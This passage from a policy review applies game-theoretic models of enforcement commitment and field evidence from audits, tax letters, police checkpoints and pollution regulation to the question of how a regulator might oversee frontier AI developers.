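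They suggest that this reasoning may help explain why violence in Mexico rose after President Felipe Calderón committed the government to a crackdown on drug trafficking at the end of 2006. When offenders respond weakly to enforcement, a regulator that switches from following to leading can end up with more violations. They do not test this explanation against others.

With a penalty of 8 instead of 0.8, a regulator that leads gets full compliance at a detection probability of 0.2, for a cost of about 0.03. If it follows, the offender commits a violation of about 0.1, which costs the regulator about 0.10. In this example, leading is better once the penalty exceeds about 1.35, roughly a third more than the offender's maximum gain. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In another of Leshem and Tabbach's examples, where the offender's gain is proportional to the violation and enforcement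 costs p², the regulator should lead if the penalty is more than a quarter of the gain.

The larger penalty also reduces violations when both sides move at once, from 0.74 to 0.21, whereas Tsebelis's argument implied that it would have no effect. The results differ because each inspection had a fixed cost in the earlier game, while here the cost of enforcement rises ever faster with p. When Leshem and Tabbach make that cost proportional to p, the penalty again has no effect on the Nash level of violation. The enforcer also no longer gains from following, because the offender can stay just below the level at which enforcement becomes worthwhile.

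### Harm that the regulator cannot undo

A regulator that waits has a reason to act only if it can still undo some of the harm. Suppose it can undo 2 percent, with the penalty back at 0.8. Enforcement initially costs 0.03 per unit of p and saves only 0.02, even against a full violation. The regulator therefore never enforces, the offender violates fully, and the cost is about 1.00. A regulator that leads can still set p at 0.71 and get full compliance at a cost of 0.54.

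Leshem and Tabbach rule this case out by assuming that a full violation always justifies some enforcement. But they note that, with simultaneous moves, the violation approaches its maximum as the reversible share approaches zero, whatever the penalty. The next table extends their example to all four combinations.

| Penalty | Share of harm reversible | Cost with simultaneous moves | Cost when leading | Cost when following |
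|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

When the harm is irreversible, a tenfold increase in the penalty doesn't help a regulator that waits, because the offender knows the regulator won't investigate. For a regulator that leads, the same increase reduces the cost from 0.54 to 0.03. With the low penalty, leading has the lower cost whenever the regulator can undo less than about 65 percent of the harm.

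The model probably makes waiting look worse than it is, because in the model the regulator gains nothing from punishing an offender. A real agency may want to protect its reputation, or the law may require it to investigate, and either would give it a reason to act after irreversible harm. But these motives deter companies only if companies expect the agency to act on them, so the regulator again needs some form of commitment.

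The distinction matters for AI because some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. A company can fix a chatbot that gives customers wrong information about refunds, but it can't recall the copies of a dangerous model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On this reasoning, a regulator could wait for complaints about the chatbot, but it should commit to a policy on the weights before the company releases them.

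### Assigning the lead by domain

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion less formally. They describe AI governance as a Stackelberg game in which the leader should depend on the domain. They want companies to lead in civil domains, such as product recommendations at Amazon or Alibaba, because a bad recommendation does little damage and officials can't easily predict where the technology is going. In military and safety-critical domains, such as medical care and autonomous driving, they want the regulator to lead, partly because a wrong decision may be irreversible.

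Zhang and colleagues also propose a capability threshold, above which the regulator leads and below which industry leads by default. This test can conflict with the one based on domain. For example, a simple system that controls a medical device falls below the threshold, so industry would lead, but it operates in a safety-critical domain, where the regulator would lead. Zhang and colleagues note that the two tests produce four combinations but do not say which test prevails. The threshold matters more for frontier developers, since the same general-purpose model may serve both shoppers and hospitals.

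The bigger gap is that Zhang and colleagues assign the role of leader and assume the leader will stick to its choice. But a regulator that companies expect to relent is not leading, as the release-day example showed. The framework is more useful for deciding where a regulator should build commitment than for working out how it could do so.

### Standards that bind companies to one another

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies working in sequence. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the final safety level, and each pays for its own work. The regulator moves first by setting a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

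In the simplest example, all the revenue and cost coefficients equal 1. If the companies split the revenue equally, the general developer earns 0.5β₁ − β₀² and the specialist earns 0.5β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

| Minimum standard | Safety after general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
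| 0.5 for general developer, 1 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The standard in the second row is slightly below the safety level that the companies would reach on their own, yet it lowers final safety. It guarantees that the specialist will bring the product up to 0.49 even if the general developer does nothing, so the general developer stops spending on safety. The specialist also loses almost all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this one-dimensional model, some weak standard on the specialist backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The effect is larger when the general developer takes a bigger share.

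In the third row, standards on both companies double safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies could not reach this outcome by agreement. Once the general developer had brought safety to 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, and the general developer would earn less than if it had never agreed. Putting the standards in law makes the companies' promises to each other credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

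So the commitment problem they study is between companies. They assume the regulator's own commitment, since any company that stays in the market must meet the standard. Without enforcement, the specialist in the third row would gain 0.06 by stopping at 0.75, so the standard works only if the specialist expects to lose more than that by violating it. A company that wants regulation to bind its business partners therefore needs the regulator to be credible too.

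### Promises made before the facts are known

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies proposals to slow frontier AI development so that safety research can catch up. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. It also promises not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, since a longer delay could let a rival catch up. It must commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is.

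Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which has published its own proposals for pacing AI. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows it down. Both numbers are judgments, and Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. Lowering the probability and the ceiling by the same proportion doesn't change the limits below.

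Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the scenario's estimated research productivity, and the total would be 17.2 months. The two promises allow 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If productivity is below 57 percent of the estimate (17.2/30), no rule can satisfy both promises.

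Gan also describes a policy that keeps them if productivity is at least 69 percent of the estimate. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path 12 months late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent, this reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, but it also leaves customers with no service for 30 months and loses 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Gan does not establish whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the estimate.

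This failure of commitment differs from the ones discussed so far. A regulator can be sincere and have all the legal powers it needs, yet still promise something impossible. If productivity is half the estimate, the regulator has to break one promise, probably under pressure from companies that point to a rival. A developer that foresees this may reasonably bet that the regulator will abandon the ceiling first.

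The regulator could promise only a ceiling on monthly risk and let the delay vary. In Gan's simulations, the delay then grows from 12 months to 25 if productivity is half the estimate and to 52 if it is a quarter. The regulator could instead promise only fixed shares of computing power for safety research and customers, which makes the dates predictable but lets the risk vary. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer operating dangerous models.

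Gan assumes that the company obeys and that outside assessors can measure the monthly risk. Nobody can currently measure it anywhere near precisely enough. The paper therefore shows which promises a regulator should avoid, but not how it could enforce the rest.

### Flexibility, and rules that adapt

The main argument against early commitment is that AI changes too quickly. Zhang and colleagues say that broad principles can stay constant but detailed rules should adapt, and that agencies struggle to guide a technology they do not understand. A regulator that binds itself to a list of tests may still be enforcing it when the tests no longer cover the main dangers. Developers would then spend money on passing those tests, and the public might think the models are safer than they are.

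The strength of this argument depends on what the regulator doesn't know. Uncertainty about the size of the harm may not matter much. In Leshem and Tabbach's example with a penalty of 8, leading costs 0.03 whether the harm is 1 or 100, because the offender complies and no harm occurs. But with a weak penalty, some violations remain, so the best level of enforcement depends on how much harm they do. Uncertainty about which conduct is dangerous is more serious, since strict enforcement doesn't help if the rule covers the wrong conduct.

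A related paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), gives a partial estimate of what a regulator loses by committing early. In simulations of rules that fix the shares of computing power, a regulator that commits before it understands the safety technology loses little, unless safety research also makes models more capable. In that case, new information changes how much computing power the regulator can set aside for safety research. Some safety research does seem to improve capabilities, so this exception could matter a great deal.

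Defenders of commitment reply that a regulator can commit to a rule that adapts, like Buol and Vaughan's cap on flood relief. The risk ceiling in Gan's model is also adaptive, since it slows development only when the risk reaches the limit. Gan also cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator is still learning about a technology's dangers.

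The reply is sound in theory, but adaptive rules are harder to commit to. Leshem and Tabbach note that an agency can bind itself to a level of enforcement by hiring investigators on contracts that are costly to break, but it may be unable to tie those contracts to the seriousness of violations. The regulator also has to measure whatever triggers a stricter response. Gan notes that a ceiling requires someone to assess the risk itself, while a rule on computing power requires only a record of how the company uses that power. Even with such a record, inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A trigger that is easy to measure may be a poor measure of the danger, but the company has more room to dispute the measurement if the trigger tracks the danger closely.

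A regulator can also commit to a procedure and leave the standard open. It might promise to inspect every model above a certain size, let outside experts update the tests each year, and publish a decision within 60 days. This keeps the rule current and makes a missed inspection or deadline easy to see, but the regulator could still complete every step and then decide to do nothing. For harm that can't be undone, the procedure should therefore end in a published licensing decision. The regulator could still give in, but only openly and before the harm occurred.

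## Checks announced in advance: village audits, tax letters and police patrols

In the models so far, the inspected party sees the announced policy, believes it and adjusts. Economists have tested this assumption with real audits and police checks, though on villagers, taxpayers and drivers rather than technology companies. In the strongest of these studies, the audit threat was assigned at random, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the threat.

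### An audit that was certain to come

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a trial in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with a grant from a national programme. The grant was typically about $8,800, more than an average village's annual budget. Officials could steal from it by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid.

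The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. In 283 villages, officials learned at the planning meeting, before construction began, that the agency would definitely audit their road and read its findings to the village. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4 percent chance. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, because officials who saw auditors in a neighboring village might have expected a visit too.

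He measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. By this measure, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing in the control villages, compared with 19.2 percent in the villages expecting an audit, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. The standard error is 4.4 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 17. When culverts, retaining walls and similar works are included, the fall is 9.1 points, with a standard error of 4.3. When villages are compared only with others in the same district and stage of the programme, the fall for the roads alone is 4.8 points, which isn't statistically significant. However, this comparison effectively drops about a quarter of the comparison groups. Around eight points is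 a fair estimate of the effect, but its size is quite uncertain.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on arrival. The auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the audits were real. Olken found no significant difference between these villages and those the auditors visited only after the engineers had measured the road.

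Even when an audit was certain (p = 1 in the inspection game), almost a fifth of the money was still missing, because the detection rate d was low and the penalty was weak. The auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or badly run tenders, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main risk was public embarrassment. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimated share of spending missing under an audit drops to 6 percent.

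Officials also shifted to conduct the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The average across all households was 30 percent. Olken suspects that jobs for relatives replaced some of the theft, although officials worried about the audit may have wanted workers they could trust.

Each audit cost $335, and the estimated net benefit was about $245 per village. The trial compared only audit rates of 4 percent and 100 percent, so it can't show whether a rate of 25 or 50 percent would have done nearly as well for less money.

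### A probability stated in a letter

A Danish experiment, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), varied the announced probability of an audit among more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

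The letters had a significant effect on self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found in their working paper that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People who had been audited the year before also reported substantially more, which suggests that the audit had raised their estimate of the chance of being caught.

The Danish tax letters give regulators the most direct evidence that people respond to a stated inspection rate. A taxpayer who believes the letter learns the rate immediately, whereas a developer would need dozens of releases to estimate it by counting inspectors' visits. But a taxpayer who receives one letter can't check the stated probability against experience, so the result depends on trust in the tax authority. A single round of letters also can't show how long the effect would last if the authority didn't carry out the audits.

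The experiment also showed that the threat of an audit has little evasion to deter outside self-reported income. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* estimates that people evaded tax on 37 percent of self-reported income but only 0.3 percent of income that a third party also reported to the authorities, as an employer does with wages. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall evasion more to this reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

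When officials match a tax return against an employer's report, p and d are both close to 1, so a threatening letter has almost no effect. The letter matters for income that officials learn about mainly from the taxpayer. A regulator that can get records from someone other than the regulated company may therefore gain more from those records than from announcing more inspections.

### Concentrating checks or spreading them

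Suppose the regulator in the earlier inspection game can inspect only 10 percent of releases, but deterrence requires a 20 percent chance of inspection. If it spreads its inspections evenly, every developer violates and the regulator's average payoff is −9.4. Although the releases are identical, it could instead choose half of them by lot, announce that these face a 20 percent chance of inspection, and leave the rest uninspected. Developers in the first half then comply while the others violate, so the same number of inspections halves the violations and raises the average payoff to −5.1.

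Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show when announced crackdowns on part of a population can prevent more crime than uniform policing. In their model, people differ in what they gain from an offence, and the crime rate depends on the intensity of policing. If each extra unit of policing prevents less crime than the one before, police should treat everyone alike. If extra units become more effective over some range, dividing people into groups policed at different intensities can work better, and police never need more than two groups. People must know which group they are in and be unable to move to the other.

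The police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders used a similar scheme on their highways. They announced in newspapers, on the radio and online that they would monitor a particular 30-to-40-kilometre section during a six-hour window, but not which direction the radar would cover, where it would stand or how long it would run. The radar ran for about three of the six hours on average and covered one of the two directions, so a driver on an announced section had a roughly 25 percent chance (½ × ½) of being monitored. Without an announcement, the estimated chance was about 0.8 percent on the A10 and 1.7 percent on the A14, the two main highways.

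Eeckhout and colleagues compared the share of drivers between 2000 and 2003 who were going fast enough to get a ticket, generally 136 km/h or more, with and without an announcement. On the A10, about 3 percent of drivers went that fast without an announcement, and an announcement lowered that share by 5 to 15.5 percent, depending on the statistical model. On the A14, the share was about 5 percent, and an announcement lowered it by 8 to 19 percent. On a shorter road near the port of Ghent, the estimates that account for traffic and the calendar are too imprecise to rule out that announcements had no effect.

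The range across models is a better guide to the uncertainty than the small standard errors on the main highways. The data cover 5.6 million vehicles but only 1,238 radar monitoring sessions, and drivers in the same session share the same weather and traffic. The police rotated the announcements fairly mechanically rather than randomising them, and fixed the schedule at least a month ahead. Almost nothing Eeckhout and colleagues checked predicted where the next announcement would fall. Some drivers may have left the highway to avoid the radar, but the alternatives were slow country roads, and obeying the limit added only about three minutes per section.

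A change in the police budget also allows a test of the theory. The number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. The theory implies that the police should use the extra capacity to extend crackdowns to more drivers at the same intensity. Announced sessions rose from 66 to 337 a year, while the chance of being monitored during a session on the A14 stayed near 25 percent.

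Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan could evade checks more easily. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints there. The trial involved 183 police stations, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for such trials. Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent, whereas fixed ones had no significant effect.

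The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints fits the evidence on how drivers behaved, although the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that the fixed checkpoints did nothing. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* reports that the police made no official announcement, so people had to discover the checks for themselves. Once they knew where a fixed checkpoint was, they could take another road. This stopped working when the checkpoints rotated, and the effect of rotation lasted for up to three months after the campaign ended. The same account reports that teams from the Police Lines, a reserve force, were better at reaching the checkpoints and staying for the assigned time, which matters because scheduled checks deter drivers only if the police carry them out.

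The Belgian police concentrated on a long section of road with poor alternatives and hid the exact spot, whereas drivers in Rajasthan could go around a fixed checkpoint. This difference can explain why the two studies appear to disagree about concentrating enforcement. In their 2024 revision, Banerjee and colleagues add that learning takes time, so police can concentrate their effort where it achieves most until offenders catch on. The best policy therefore depends on how quickly people learn and how easily they can go elsewhere.

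### Patrols drawn by lot

Two American security agencies have applied Stackelberg game theory directly to scheduling patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, software that the airport's police have used since August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and later to assign dog patrols to its terminals. In the game, the police are the leader and a possible attacker is the follower.

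The program assigns a probability to each combination of checkpoints, giving more weight to places where an attack would do more harm, and draws each schedule from these probabilities. It also allows for several kinds of attacker, since the police don't know whether they face a terrorist, a smuggler or a petty criminal. Pita and colleagues assume that attackers learn the probabilities by watching the airport over time but can't know which roads the police will block on a given morning, so the police don't have to keep the probabilities secret. Officers can override a schedule, and the program warns them when a change might make it worse.

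PROTECT does a similar job for Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour, where it came into use in 2011. It assumes a less rational attacker, who tends to choose better targets but doesn't always pick the best one, much like the partly random players that matched Rauhut and Junker's data in the Leipzig experiments.

Neither system has evidence of deterrence comparable to that from the trials in Java or Rajasthan. The Los Angeles airport police gave very positive feedback after a six-month trial, and the U.S. Coast Guard reports that PROTECT removed predictable patterns in Boston and sent more patrols to high-value sites. Both are evidence that the schedules improved. A team playing attackers also compared the Boston patrols before and after the change. Such exercises can find weaknesses that a planner missed, but the players risk neither prison nor death, so their judgement may differ from that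 of real attackers. Attacks on any one airport or harbour are so rare that years without one would be weak evidence that the patrols prevented them.

ARMOR also optimises only against the payoffs its users enter, so if the police misjudge what an attacker wants, it will protect the wrong places.

### When to reveal the rate and hide the schedule

A regulator can disclose how often it inspects without disclosing when or where. The cases combine the two in different ways.

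| Case | What people knew about the rate | What they knew about place and time | Could they behave well only for the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village audits | Certain audit | The project, but not the exact date | Hardly, since engineers could examine the road later |
| Belgian speed checks | More monitoring than usual | Road section and six-hour window | Yes, if they could see the radar |
| Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan | Only what they learned by driving | Only what they learned by driving | Not easily, since the checkpoint moved among three places |
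| Los Angeles airport | Assumed to learn it by watching | Not that day's checkpoints | Only if they found out which roads were unguarded that day |

Publishing the rate helps when the true rate is high enough to deter and people would otherwise underestimate it. If the rate is too low to deter, offenders learn from publication that they are fairly safe. In the earlier inspection game, a developer complies if it believes the rate is 0.3 but stops if it learns that the true rate is 0.1.

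Some criminologists have recommended exploiting this gap. Eeckhout and colleagues cite Lawrence Sherman, who wanted police to publicise a crackdown and then wind it down in secret, though he warned that the tactic would stop working if overused. It works only while people overestimate the risk of being caught. The learning in Rajasthan suggests that they may not do so for long, and a regulator caught bluffing would have more trouble getting people to believe its next announcement.

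The case for hiding the place and time of a check depends on what the inspected party can do with the information. A driver who knows where the speed radar is can slow down for a few hundred metres. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* suggests that surprise may be especially useful when a firm can take steps to avoid detection. But if the conduct leaves a lasting trace, advance notice weakens the check much less. A village couldn't cheaply add missing gravel to a finished road just before the auditors arrived.

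An AI regulator could therefore safely give notice before inspecting records that a developer can't alter, such as test logs already filed with an outside body. It should give less notice before checking how staff handle a dangerous model from day to day. The regulator must also publish its inspection schedule eventually, or it could skip inspections without anyone noticing. It could deposit the schedule with an independent auditor in January and publish it in December, alongside a list of the inspections it carried out.

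### From thousands of drivers to a handful of companies

These studies measure averages across many small parties. Cutting missing road money by eight percentage points is a success even though much theft continues, because each theft does limited harm. If an announced check leads four frontier developers to test properly and a fifth to release a dangerous model, the average looks good but the policy may still have failed. A single release might cause irreversible harm, so a regulator could hardly announce that it would leave half of all releases unchecked, as in the example above.

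Small samples also make it hard to find out whether a policy works. Even the trial in Java, with 608 villages, gave only an imprecise estimate. A regulator overseeing five developers would learn little from assigning two of them to a control group. The serious events it wants to prevent are also rare, so it would have to judge its policy mainly by intermediate measures, such as how thoroughly companies test.

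The greatest difference between these cases and frontier AI is probably bargaining power. A driver in Flanders can't negotiate over where the police put the radar, and a village head in Java had little influence over the national audit agency. A frontier developer can dispute the scope of an evaluation, delay access to a model, lobby to cut the regulator's budget or warn that a rival will release first. The regulator may also depend on the company's engineers to explain the system it is inspecting. Olken cautioned that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they met repeatedly, and suggested rotating the auditors. An AI regulator would face the same few companies every year, though the risk might be excessive familiarity rather than bribery. Rotation would be difficult in either case because so few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

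The trials also don't test the commitment problem that makes leadership difficult. In Java, the audits were part of a funded experiment, and the agency carried them out as promised. The Belgian police appear to have carried out every check they planned. The studies therefore show how people respond when authorities keep their promises, but not whether an agency would keep its promises under pressure from a powerful company.

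Having only a few companies to oversee has some advantages. A regulator can write to each of them directly, and their lawyers will read the letter closely. If the regulator inspects one company, the others are likely to hear about it, so a few early inspections could show that the threat is real, as the first round of audits was meant to do in Java. Cloud providers' records of how much computing power a developer uses might also serve some of the same purpose as employers' reports in Denmark, though a company that owns its data centres would have no such third party.

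The regulator may not need to ration inspections. If five companies each had six major releases a year, inspecting them all would take 30 inspections, which a well-funded agency could plausibly manage. It would then face the same problem as the auditors in Java, who visited every village they had warned but often couldn't prove what had happened to the money.

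## Pollution control: reputation, escalation and discretion

The auditors in Java and the police in Flanders carried out the checks they had announced. Environmental agencies, by contrast, often find a violation and take no action, so their records show how companies behave both when a regulator acts and when it doesn't. Factories also resemble AI developers more than villagers or drivers do. They employ engineers and lawyers, know more about their own operations than the inspectors do, and supply much of the evidence themselves.

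### One fine, many mills

Like the insurance company in Schelling's example, a regulator can build a reputation for acting even when no law requires it to act. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, estimated the effect of such a reputation on compliance among American paper mills.

The study covered 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report monthly how much oxygen-depleting waste and suspended solids it discharged. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which came from eight of the authorities. The fines averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000.

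A mill can't observe how willing the regulator is to punish violations, so it infers this from what happens to violators. A fine on a neighbouring mill suggests that violations are riskier than it thought, while a run of unpunished violations suggests they are less risky. Shimshack and Ward therefore estimated the effect of a fine on all mills under the same authority, and then any additional effect on the fined mill.

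In the year after a fine, mills across the state were about 64 percent less likely to commit a violation than the model predicts they would have been without it. In the second year they were about 27 percent less likely, though the estimate behind that figure is not statistically significant. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, whose first-year reduction was 67 percent, and the additional effect on the fined mill could be zero.

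Milder measures had much less effect. The authorities issued 44 formal orders and notices, which had no detectable effect on compliance. An extra inspection reduced violations, but far less than an extra fine, and the effect had mostly faded by the second year. The size of the fine also mattered little. A fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by 0.11 percent, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7 percent. The mills probably learned most from seeing that the authority was willing to issue fines at all.

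These percentages apply to a small number of recorded violations, about two per authority per year on average. A fine in a typical state would therefore have prevented one or two violations the following year.

The study's main weakness is that the authorities chose when to fine. An authority that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways that the mills notice, in which case the estimate would overstate the fine's effect. Fines also tend to follow periods with unusually many violations, after which violations might have fallen anyway. The second explanation is less likely, because unusual runs of violations faded within about three months, whereas the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

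The data also come from the mills, and a mill that fears a fine may hide its violations instead of stopping them. Shimshack and Ward point out that employees can go to prison for false reporting. They also found no significant difference in reported compliance between months with and without an inspector on site, including in the year after a fine. But they acknowledge that a mill could pass this test by quickly cutting its discharge when an inspector arrived. Mills had some warning, since inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers first.

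This kind of deterrence depends on other companies seeing the fine. Shimshack and Ward left out states with fewer than four major mills, partly because they wanted to study how a fine on one mill affects the others. A fine on one of five frontier developers could influence only the other four. The regulator would also have to win its first case against a company with the money to fight for years, and the other four would learn from the outcome if the regulator backed down.

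### Penalties that rise with the record

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its enforcement of the Clean Air Act on a plant's history. A plant with an unresolved violation is a regular violator. One with serious or repeated violations can become a high-priority violator, which brings more inspections, higher fines, and deadlines for both the plant and the agency. The plant can leave this status only by resolving all its outstanding violations, including minor ones that would never have triggered it.

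*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) illustrates this with a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a valve that should have been open was closed, and the resulting leak released benzene. The refinery became a high-priority violator. When it had a minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, the fine was twice as high because of this status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

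The study covers 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. In an earlier version, Blundell and colleagues report that regulators inspected compliant plants in 8.5 percent of quarters, regular violators in 23.4 percent and high-priority violators in 39.6 percent. Average fines per quarter for the same three groups were about $40, $610 and $8,050. High-priority violators therefore paid about 13 times as much as regular violators, although their pollution did only 1.7 times as much damage.

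An example shows why a regulator might want such a steep increase. Suppose a plant breaks the limit by accident and will break it again next quarter unless it makes a repair that costs 6. If every violation carries a fine of 7, the plant pays 7 for the accident and then makes the repair to avoid a second fine. If the first violation is free and the second costs 7, the plant has the same reason to make the repair, but the regulator never has to fine it. Blundell and colleagues use a two-period example of this kind in their appendix.

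Fines create problems for the agency as well as the plant, so avoiding them matters. Blundell and colleagues note that bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps limit the fines the EPA can impose, and that closing plants over small infractions would undermine support for the agency. Escalation also helps with Schelling's problem that some threats are too large to be believed. A regulator can more easily defend a large penalty if it starts with a small one and raises it only when a company has ignored earlier warnings.

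To estimate the value of escalation, they built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing in pollution control against the inspections, fines and other burdens it expects if it doesn't. They then changed the fines in the model and calculated how plants would respond in the long run.

| Fines in the model | Plants with high-priority status | Plants inspected per quarter | Average fine per plant and quarter | Pollution damage per plant and quarter |
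|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | 9.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | 20.5% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fines for all violators, total damage unchanged | 2.8% | 9.9% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| High-priority fines doubled | 1.0% | 9.3% | $360 | $1.48 million |

If the EPA stopped escalating fines but collected the same total amount, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep damage unchanged without escalation, it would have to collect about six times as much. Steeper escalation would add little, since doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduces damage by only about 3 percent.

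Instead of escalation, economists usually recommend charging each violator for the extra damage it does. In the model, this reduces total damage by a further 14 percent but makes the average fine 173 times as high. An agency that could impose fines of that size without political trouble would have less need for escalation.

These results come from a model, and the second row describes a system far from anything in the data. The standard error on the $4.04 million is $1.19 million, so damage could plausibly rise by much less or much more than 164 percent. Removing escalation in the model also removes the other costs of high-priority status, such as bad publicity, which seem to be substantial for some plants. For most plants, an investment costs the equivalent of $218,000 to $450,000 in fines. Fines alone, at an average of $8,050 a quarter, would take almost seven years to reach the lower figure.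 The 164 percent therefore measures the effect of the whole system of escalating scrutiny, including higher fines.

The model also assumes that plants correctly predict how the EPA will treat them in each status. It can therefore estimate what an escalating policy achieves once companies believe it, but not whether an agency could make them believe a new one. The EPA's rules helped make its policy believable by tying high-priority violator status to written criteria and setting deadlines for its own officials. But several of the criteria left room for judgment, and the agency narrowed them in 2014. It also abolished the watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, which had drawn unwelcome attention to those plants from politicians and local groups.

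Escalation can work on a single company, but only if the company violates repeatedly and the early violations are tolerable. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that it deters first violations too weakly, in order to deter later ones more strongly. An AI regulator could reasonably use it for late incident reports or incomplete test records. It would be a poor way to prevent the release of dangerous model weights, because the first violation may do all the harm.

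### What inspectors lose when a rule fixes their visits

In the inspection game, every developer was the same, so it didn't matter which one the regulator inspected. Real factories differ widely, and an experienced inspector often has some idea which are the worst. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a regulator makes more visits but can't choose where the extra ones go.

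J-PAL's summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and required that the extra visits go to plants chosen at random. The treated plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

The regulator kept its commitment to inspect more often, but the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves, a worse result than a supporter of binding rules would have expected. Using records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimate in the 2014 version of the paper that the average inspection in the treatment group cost the plant about half as much as one in the control group. They attribute this to inspectors saving the visits they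 choose for the worst polluters.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how the regulator assigned them, so Duflo and colleagues used a model to separate the two effects. They found that the regulator targeted its own inspections aggressively. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model and describes one agency in one state.

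Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. This is consistent with the threefold advantage, because even a rough idea of where to look is valuable when a few plants do most of the damage. Suppose that 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and that an inspection reduces pollution by 10 units at one of these and by 1 unit anywhere else. A random inspection reduces pollution by 1.9 units on average. An inspector who picks an extreme polluter half the time averages 5.5, almost three times as much. Better information could nearly double that reduction.

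This seriously qualifies the case for commitment. A statute that fixes who gets inspected and when makes a missed visit easy to see, but it also stops inspectors from acting on complaints, odd readings or a plant's past behaviour. The American water rules in Shimshack and Ward's study limited inspectors' use of their own judgment and also made their visits more predictable. The authorities had to inspect every major mill at least once a year, and a Supreme Court ruling required the EPA to choose mills by neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last visit, which ruled out purely random inspections.

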